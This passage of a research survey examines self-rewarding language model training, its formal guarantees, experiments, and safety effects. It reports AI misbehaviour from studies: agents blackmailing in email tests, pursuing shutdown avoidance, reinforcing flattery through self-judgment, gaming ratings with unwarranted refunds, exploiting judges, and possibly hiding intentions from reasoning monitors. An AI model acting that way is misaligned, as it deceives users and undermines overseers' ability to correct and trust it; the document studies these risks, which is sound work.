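$$\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y \mid x)\cdot \pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y \mid x)^{1/\beta} \;=\; \pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

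With $\beta = 1$, the new policy is proportional to the square of the old one. If three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38. Dividing by that sum gives new probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 after rounding. A second round, with the new policy as both judge and reference, gives 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02.

The order of the answers never changes, and the calculation is the same whichever answer is right. Accuracy rises from 50% to 87% when the first answer is right and falls from 30% to 11% when the second is right.

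The process continues only because the judge and the reference change between rounds. If both were frozen, as in strict direct RLAIF, the best policy under this reward would stay at 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 no matter how long training ran. A judge that follows a written standard may rank a less probable answer first, so the formula only loosely describes Self-Rewarding Language Models.

Sampling can sharpen a model only toward responses that appear in the samples. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the average of $1/\pi(y^* \mid x)$, where $y^*$ is the most probable response. If a model gives that response one time in a thousand, it has to generate about a thousand responses to produce it once. Reinforcement learning that explores unusual responses can avoid this limit under further conditions.

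Only experiments can show whether the most probable response is good. Huang and colleagues had seven models write 50 responses per question on six tasks and picked the most probable one. This often beat greedy decoding. On MATH, correct responses from the small model Phi-3.5-Mini were noticeably more probable than incorrect ones.

### What the 2026 guarantees cover

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* extends this analysis to repeated rounds, with the same log-probability as the reward. It first proves that a single round must fail on some problems if the starting model is too unsure for the number of examples. For instance, a model that spreads its probability almost evenly over $M$ responses needs many more than $M$ examples.

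The main theorem concerns the model after $T$ rounds with $n$ examples each. Let $y_T^*$ be that model's own most probable response. The share of prompts on which it gives $y_T^*$ a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most about

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt{n}}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{c}} + \frac{\sqrt{\kappa_0}}{\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{(T-1)/2}}\right]$$

with high probability and up to constant and logarithmic factors. $\kappa_0$ is the average of $1/\pi_0(y_0^* \mid x)$ for the starting model, so it is large when that model is unsure. $c$ is the lowest probability that the model of any round gives its top response on any prompt. $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a top response and the runner-up. The theorem assumes that $c$ and $\gamma$ are above zero, that the class of possible models contains the ideal policy, and that $\beta$ is no larger than about $1/\sqrt{n}$.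 (The paper's objective writes the weight of the KL penalty as $1/\beta$, but its training loss uses $\beta$ as in the derivation above.)

The second term in the brackets shrinks with every round, but it is never larger than the first. Since $c$ is a minimum over all rounds, including the starting point, $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$. Extra rounds can therefore at most halve the bound, which holds only up to a constant anyway. The paper concludes that iteration overcomes a poor start, but its assumptions already limit how much a poor start can worsen the bound.

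The condition on $\beta$ is also extreme. With 10,000 examples, $1/\sqrt{n}$ is 0.01, and setting $\beta$ to that value makes the exponent in the sharpening formula 101. This would move nearly all the probability to the first of the three answers in one round. The theorem is about the model's confidence in its own top response, so a model that is certain of a wrong answer fully satisfies it.

### Self-made labels against true ones

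Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, measured what a model loses when it trains on its own verdicts instead of correct ones. They used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver must work out who always tells the truth and who always lies. Gemma 3 models of three sizes attempted puzzles with two or three people and judged each of their solutions several times. Solutions that a model mostly judged right became winners for DPO, and those it mostly judged wrong became losers. In a variant with revision, the model rewrote a solution it had rejected, and the two versions became a training pair if it accepted the new one. In the control, the researchers used the true solutions to determine winners and losers.

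The table gives accuracy in percent on puzzles with two to eight people.

| Training | 1 billion parameters | 4 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 | 31.0 | 47.5 |
| Own verdicts | 8.4 | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| Own verdicts, with revision | 7.8 | 42.2 | 52.8 |
| True solutions | 12.5 | 46.6 | 53.6 |

Without revision, the middle model's own verdicts produced 62% of the gain that true solutions did. With revision, the largest model got 87%. The smallest model gained almost nothing. After a second round on puzzles with four or five people, the middle model reached 44.8% with its own verdicts, compared with 53.3% after two rounds with true solutions. It solved more puzzles on a single attempt, but the share it could solve in at least one of 32 attempts hardly changed, as expected from sharpening.

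Even this method depended on answers from outside the model. A solution entered the training data only if enough of the model's judgments agreed. The second row of the table shows each model's result at the best of four agreement thresholds, which can be identified only by using puzzles with known solutions. With the strictest threshold, the largest model stayed at 47.5%, where it had started.

The gains were smaller outside puzzles. Qi and colleagues also trained the middle model on 20,000 reasoning prompts, some with no checkable answer. Its score rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH-500 and fell from 89.2% to 89.0% on GSM8K.

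Using true answers only to filter a model's own solutions also has a limit. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B for three rounds on the same stream of problems, varying the source of the solutions and the filter. They tested it on 60 AIME problems, with 128 attempts at each. Before fine-tuning, the model had solved 22 of these problems no more than five times in 1,408 attempts. The last column shows how many of the 22 clearly improved.

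| Solutions and filter | Change in accuracy, in points | Rarely solved problems that improved |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own, by majority vote (three runs) | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 2, 1, 0 |
| The model's own, by answer key (one run) | +1.8 | 2 |
| A stronger model's, by answer key (three runs) | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 10, 11, 8 |

The answer key did no better than the vote in these runs. The large gains came from solutions written by another model, gpt-oss-120b, but this does not show that those solutions taught wholly new abilities. On the ten problems the untrained model had never solved, outside solutions led by only five to two over all runs, which could be chance. The experiment also covered only one starting model and three short rounds.

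Xu and colleagues tested the untrained model twice to find out how much of such a result noise can produce. In the second test, it solved 7 of the 25 AIME problems that it had failed in all 128 attempts in the first. Under a common criterion, solving those seven would have counted as acquiring new abilities.

Their records also show losses that an average hides. On 1,163 math problems that the model could solve some of the time, training with the answer key raised accuracy by 5.6 points. But the model no longer reliably solved 106 problems that it had reliably solved before. After majority-vote training, the number was 88. For an untrained model tested the same number of times, it was typically 8.

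All three reinforcement learning runs that used the vote as a reward on the same stream ended in endless repetition. In one run, the vote's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 85.1% while the share of test responses cut off at the length limit rose from 47% to 96%. A stopping rule based on the vote would not have stopped that run.

### Gains and the strength of the check

Chen and colleagues survey 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and rank training signals by reliability. Proof checkers and other formal verifiers come first, followed by running and testing code, then learned judges, and finally the model's own confidence or agreement with itself. Chen and colleagues observe that researchers have demonstrated stronger self-improvement with more reliable signals.

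They call this ranking a qualitative pattern, "not a measured law". It is also confounded by subject matter, since proof checkers work on theorems and judges work on letters and essays. Qi and colleagues' puzzles are better evidence for part of the ranking, because only the source of the labels changed in those experiments.

A strong signal isn't enough either. Chen and colleagues describe a study of training on code in which accuracy rose and then collapsed, sometimes to near zero, although the reward came from a genuine check. They give more weight to the Mirror Loop experiment, in which models from three providers criticized and revised their own text for ten rounds. The amount of change per round fell by 55%, and a single outside check in the third round increased it again. These results don't show whether the text improved.

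The survey concludes that fully closed loops degrade, but leaves open how little outside signal is enough. Qi and colleagues' two-round experiment offers one data point. When the second round used true solutions, the middle model reached 53.3% whether its first round had used true solutions or its own verdicts.

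## How the safety arguments changed

Researchers can use an answer key to measure how much accuracy a model loses by grading itself. There is no answer key for values such as honesty or concern about harm, so the case for letting a model judge them depends more on argument. In 2022 the argument was that models could help people supervise AI. By 2025 the usual reason for doing without human labels was to make models more capable.

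### Critiques for a person who decides

Saunders and colleagues were working on scalable oversight, the problem of giving a model good feedback on tasks that people find hard to evaluate. They worried that if evaluators didn't check carefully, a model would learn to write answers that look good but contain flaws those evaluators tend to miss. Their case for critiques has three premises:

1. It is easier to check a reported flaw than to find one. A programmer can confirm a bug much faster after someone has pointed to the line.
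2. People can therefore train a model to write good critiques, even of answers they couldn't evaluate alone.
3. A critic as capable as the model that wrote the answer will notice the flaws that matter and be able to state them.

If these hold, a person with such a critic can supervise a model whose work the person could not otherwise evaluate.

In the experiment on summaries, labelers who saw critiques found about 50% more flaws, which supports the claim that critiques help. The experiment gives weaker evidence that a critic can state what matters, because the models were better at identifying flawed summaries than at explaining the flaws. Most of the texts were under 2,048 tokens, so labelers could read them in full and verify the critiques. It remains unclear whether the method works when nobody can read everything the critic refers to. A bad critique could do only limited damage, though,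 because a person could reject it.

### A few readable principles

Bai and colleagues also wanted to make human supervision go further, but they had people write rules for judging harm instead of judging each response. They argue that anyone can read 16 sentences, object to one and change it, which is easier than working out what goal is expressed by tens of thousands of labels, a task they consider impossible for a person. They also claim that the model can apply a written principle about as well as a labeler can, and that it "remains aligned" with the intended goals while doing so. If all this is true, people oversee a model better by writing a few principles than by labeling responses. Bai and colleagues add that RLHF was already a step in this direction, because a preference model, not a person, scores the responses during reinforcement learning.

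SIGMA tests whether editing a written standard changes a model's behavior as a reader would expect. Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues varied the specification that their model read while writing its training responses. A specification that covered only safety reduced misconduct the most, but the model's score on harmless tasks dropped from 76.6 to 66.8. One that covered only helpfulness did little to stop the model from carrying out harmful requests. Someone reading the specifications could have predicted both results, which suggests that people can steer a model by editing what it reads.

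However, cutting the specification down to its headings made it less effective. A list that people can read at a glance may therefore guide a model less well than a long explanation, and Anthropic's current constitution is a long document.

The argument is weakest where it assumes an aligned supervisor, because people can't tell from reading a principle how the feedback model will interpret it. When over-trained constitutional models began telling users that they were valued and worthy, the researchers learned this from the models' responses rather than from the principles.

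Bai and colleagues warned that if training needs less human feedback, developers can more easily release a model that people have never thoroughly tested or observed, and it may fail in ways nobody foresaw. The same methods also make it easier to train a deliberately harmful model. But fewer people would have to do the unpleasant work of provoking models into harmful responses.

### From oversight to cost and capability

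Google's comparison of RLAIF with RLHF led to a simpler argument. Human labels are expensive, and people like policies trained on a language model's labels as much as those trained on human labels, so the cheaper labels can replace the human ones. The results support this for summaries and helpful replies. But the comparison relied on human raters, who couldn't judge a task too difficult for them, so the argument doesn't extend to systems that outperform people.

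Yuan and colleagues began by arguing that an agent better than people needs better feedback than people can give, but that a reward model trained on human preferences may be limited to human level.

Training on human judgments can take a policy past human level, because people can recognize a good backflip without being able to do one. Simonds and colleagues likewise trained a model to beat its GPT-4o judge at calculus. Human judgment becomes a limit only where people can't tell a better response from a worse one, and there they also can't tell whether a self-judging model has improved or has only become more confident.

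Yuan and colleagues also hoped self-reward might improve safety. Their model got better at judging over the rounds, so later versions might catch safety problems that earlier ones missed. That would require skill at judging helpfulness to carry over to judging harm. None of the five points in their scoring prompt concerns harm, so a clear, expert answer to a dangerous request could get a full score. Yuan and colleagues left safety evaluation and safety training to future work.

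Researchers who then removed labels altogether, as in TTRL, Intuitor and Absolute Zero, justified their methods mainly on grounds of capability. Absolute Zero also calls for more attention to safety, but its reward does not depend on safety. Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues observe that earlier methods of self-generated supervision targeted either skills with checkable results or general chat quality.

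### When the judge shares the policy's values

In ordinary RLHF, a policy that starts to flatter users faces a reward model that other people's choices have shaped. That reward model may favor flattery too, but it doesn't change whenever the policy does. Self-rewarding training removes this separation, which leads to an objection:

1. Training corrects a fault only if the judge gives the faulty response a lower score.
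2. A model that acts on a mistaken value will often approve of that value when it judges.
3. In self-rewarding training, nobody else scores the response.
4. Training will therefore often leave the mistaken value in place or strengthen it.

The sharpening formula describes the extreme case, where a model's judgments exactly match its habits. Suppose a model gives either an honest answer or a flattering one. With $\beta = 1$, one round of training raises the share of honest answers to 84% if it starts at 70%, but lowers it to 16% if it starts at 30%. The average reward rises in both cases, so it can't be used to tell whether the model is becoming more honest or more flattering.

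People are more likely to notice a model's factual mistakes than its flattery. A model with a false belief about a programming language will eventually write code that doesn't run, but one that flatters people can keep completing tasks and pleasing users.

A judge can be more or less independent of the policy it grades, and using a separate judge does not guarantee independence. Anthropic's crowdworkers were separate from the policy and still rewarded evasive answers. A frozen copy of the policy, as in Google's strict direct RLAIF, has all the faults the policy starts with, so it is unlikely to correct them. But because it stays fixed, it may penalize new faults that the policy develops during training. A judge that changes along with the policy may come to share the new faults too.

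### Could a model with good values preserve them?

The same calculation suggests a reply. Self-judgment strengthened honesty in the model that was already mostly honest, so a model with good values might use its judgments to protect them. This requires several things to be true:

1. The starting model judges by good values, at least when it has a written standard to follow.
2. It recognizes violations in situations that its earlier training didn't cover.
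3. The policy learns to meet the judge's standard instead of exploiting the judge's mistakes.
4. If the judge changes from round to round, each new version keeps the same values.

SIGMA is the best evidence that a model can judge by better values than it acts on. In the email-agent test, the model blackmailed someone in 92.3% of the blackmail scenarios before training. Training it on its own grades cut this to 9.0% with fine-tuning and 26.7% with reinforcement learning. So a model that misbehaves doesn't always approve of the same misbehavior when it judges, contrary to what the objection assumes.

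Other measures improved as well. When users challenged the model's answers, it ended with the correct answer on 86.3% of questions after fine-tuning, up from 84.2%. On a test of whether it pursues aims such as avoiding shutdown, the rate at which it did so fell from 56.6% to 19.7%. That test is crude, though. Without fine-tuning, the model's rate fell to 17.1% when the researchers turned off its written reasoning, because it then refused more often.

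Training used only single-turn conversations, but the improvement carried over to the email test and a test of harmful requests, where agents acted over many turns. Much of the improvement depended on the model reasoning before it acted. As an email agent, the fine-tuned model had an average misconduct rate of 3.8% with written reasoning and 38.4% without it. The model before fine-tuning averaged 84.0% without reasoning.

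The model normally reviewed each training task and its grading criteria and revised them until they passed. When the researchers used the first drafts instead, the average rate after reinforcement learning rose from 9.0% to 20.3%. The same model had written the drafts, so a model can find some of its own mistakes without outside help.

The reply is harder to defend over many rounds. Yuan and colleagues ran more than one round of self-reward but didn't measure safety, and Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues measured safety after only one round. In Zhong's experiment, where the model had no written standard, 60 runs from the same starting point all ended up different. Policies have also learned to exploit judges that shared their starting weights, including under three of the four judging prompts Simonds and colleagues tried.

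People wrote SIGMA's specification, and other researchers' benchmarks showed that the training had worked. Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues warn that their method amplifies the model's own interpretation of the specification, so it could also reinforce flawed or narrow values. Even if self-judgment preserves values, someone outside the training loop still has to establish that those values were good to begin with.

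### Safety after self-training

Several teams have measured what happens to a model's safety when it trains on its own tasks. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (September 2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues introduced the term "misevolution" for harmful changes that arise as a system improves itself. They tested four published Absolute Zero models, and the Qwen2.5 models from which those were trained, on HarmBench (about 400 harmful requests or questions), HEx-PHI (about 300), SALAD-Bench (about 21,300) and RedCode-Gen (160 requests for malicious code). For each model before and after self-training, the table gives the percentage of safe responses or, for RedCode-Gen, the percentage of requests refused.

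| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7 billion parameters | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| General, 14 billion | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Coder, 7 billion | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Coder, 14 billion | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

Safety declined in all 14 comparisons, although the smallest decline could be due to chance. The smaller Coder model refused 50 of the 160 requests for malicious code before the training and only one afterwards. Shao, Ren and colleagues also repeated the training for 200 steps on the two smaller models, tested them every ten steps, and found that safety declined gradually. The problems the models wrote for themselves contained nothing explicitly harmful. Further safety training raised the smaller general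 model's HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original 64.0%.

Absolute Zero's reward comes from a Python interpreter, so these results don't test the objection to self-judgment. They show that safety can decline even when the reward is independent and accurate, if it doesn't measure safety. The starting models had no instruction tuning, so some of their "safe" responses may have been failures to follow a harmful request. In that case, part of the decline would reflect greater ability.

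The study doesn't establish that self-improvement caused the decline. *SEABench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that improve themselves, criticizes the study for comparing systems before and after self-improvement without ruling out chance or other causes. A better control would train the same models for as long on problems collected by people. If their safety fell just as much, the cause would be reinforcement learning on code in general, not the model's role in writing the problems.

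In a follow-up, *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) started with three small instruction-tuned models, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, that reliably refused harmful requests. They trained the models for 500 steps using Absolute Zero and EVOL-RL, another method based on self-generated problems. The models refused 96% to 99% of 520 harmful requests before training and about 70% to 75% afterward, with most of the drop in the first 200 steps. Failure to follow instructions can't easily explain this result, since these models could already follow them.

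Their remedy keeps part of the original model as a fixed reference. They break the network's activity into features, find the small set $S$ that most strongly promotes refusal (under 2% of the total), and penalize training for changing it:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{evol}}(\theta) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{k \in S} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_k(x;\theta_0)\,\|\,f_k(x;\theta)\big)\Big]$$

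Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{evol}}$ is the ordinary self-training objective, which training maximizes, $f_k(x;\theta)$ is the activity of feature $k$ on prompt $x$, $\theta_0$ is the original weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Liu, Fu and Ho report that the penalty preserved safety better than adding a safety reward model, with little loss of capability.

They also prove that if the penalty term (the average before multiplying by $\lambda$) stays below $\epsilon$, the average probability of refusal changes by at most $C\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The constant $C$ depends on the model, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any particular refusal rate. The method also preserves the original model's behavior, including any flaws in how it refused.

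An agent can become less safe without any change to its weights. Shao, Ren and colleagues gave a coding agent notes it had distilled from three rounds of its own work. Its refusal rate on RedCode-Gen fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat the notes as references, not rules, raised the rate to 66.9%.

In a simulated customer-service job, another agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It began to associate refunds with good ratings, and by round 60 it was behaving much less safely on test requests. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also found that safety fell even when agents learned from harmless experience. It fell further when that experience put more emphasis on carrying out tasks.

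### Traits that pass through a model's own data

Judges can pass on traits through their labels on unrelated text, and models can also pass them on through text they write. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues prompted a teacher model to show a trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it continued lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on those numbers. The student sometimes picked up the obsession, and could not only name cats as its favorite animal but also answer "Purrfect!" The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

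Researchers disagree about how widely this effect applies. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If that is right, methods that update all of a model's weights may carry less risk.

Where the effect occurs, an independent judge may not be enough to stop it, because a judge that reads lists of numbers would find no sign of the trait to penalize. Researchers would have to test the student's behavior afterward or avoid using data from a teacher with the trait.

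The teacher in these experiments doesn't have to intend anything. In October 2026 Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, reported that a model had sometimes reasoned about how its behavior in training would shape its successors. If a model that reasoned this way also supplied its own reward, it could influence its successors more directly through the scores it gave. This could preserve good values or bad ones, depending on what the model was trying to protect.

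### Positions on self-improving AI in September 2026

In September 2026, public debate turned to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Companies define the term differently, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* Some apply it to any AI feedback that improves a model, which would include Constitutional AI, introduced in 2022. Others mean a process that runs without people.

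Most of the debate concerned AI that does research, which differs from a model that supplies its own reward. A research AI can write code and run experiments while the resulting model is still tested against an answer key or by human evaluators. Yuan and colleagues' model graded its own answers but did no research. The two cases overlap if a research AI designs the judge that will train its successor, because its mistakes about values could then enter the successor's reward.

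OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described AI doing research while people set priorities and decided which results to pursue. By mid-August, the company's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labor. In the preceding six months, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI hoped that automated researchers could help solve alignment, but said it did not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely and could not assume that safety work would keep pace.

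On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, discussed rewards from AI judges that apply a specification or constitution in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He considers this approach very effective in the average case, but it can be brittle because it depends on which situations the training covers and how well the model generalizes from them. In a recent security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents respected the rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of their training.

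OpenAI's main independent check is to monitor the model's written reasoning. The company tries not to reward or penalize that reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in it. Pachocki warns that this check is becoming less reliable because reasoning increasingly mixes with messages and tool use that training does supervise, and because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing their reasoning down.

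SIGMA's reinforcement learning version grades only the final response, while its fine-tuning version also trains on the model's reasoning. Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues do not settle how this affects monitoring.

Pachocki wrote in an essay that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He called for more alignment research, voluntary slowdowns and mandatory safety standards. The Next Web, in *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, noted that the essay appeared three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

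People outside the companies disagreed about how new the danger was. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called the pursuit of autonomous self-improvement probably the worst idea in human history. He worried about speed, because AI systems work much faster than people and each advance could bring the next one sooner. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, noted that developers had used older models to help build newer ones for years. Earlier attempts to use models to train and improve other models had produced small gains but no large creative leaps.

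Other developers took different positions. Elon Musk had said in March that people were gradually becoming less involved in improving xAI's Grok models, and that the process might be fully automated by the end of 2026 and no later than 2027. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft had argued in 2025 for advanced AI that works within limits, without a high degree of autonomy. Anthropic reported that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development under human supervision. The company said it would slow or pause its work if its global competitors verifiably did the same.
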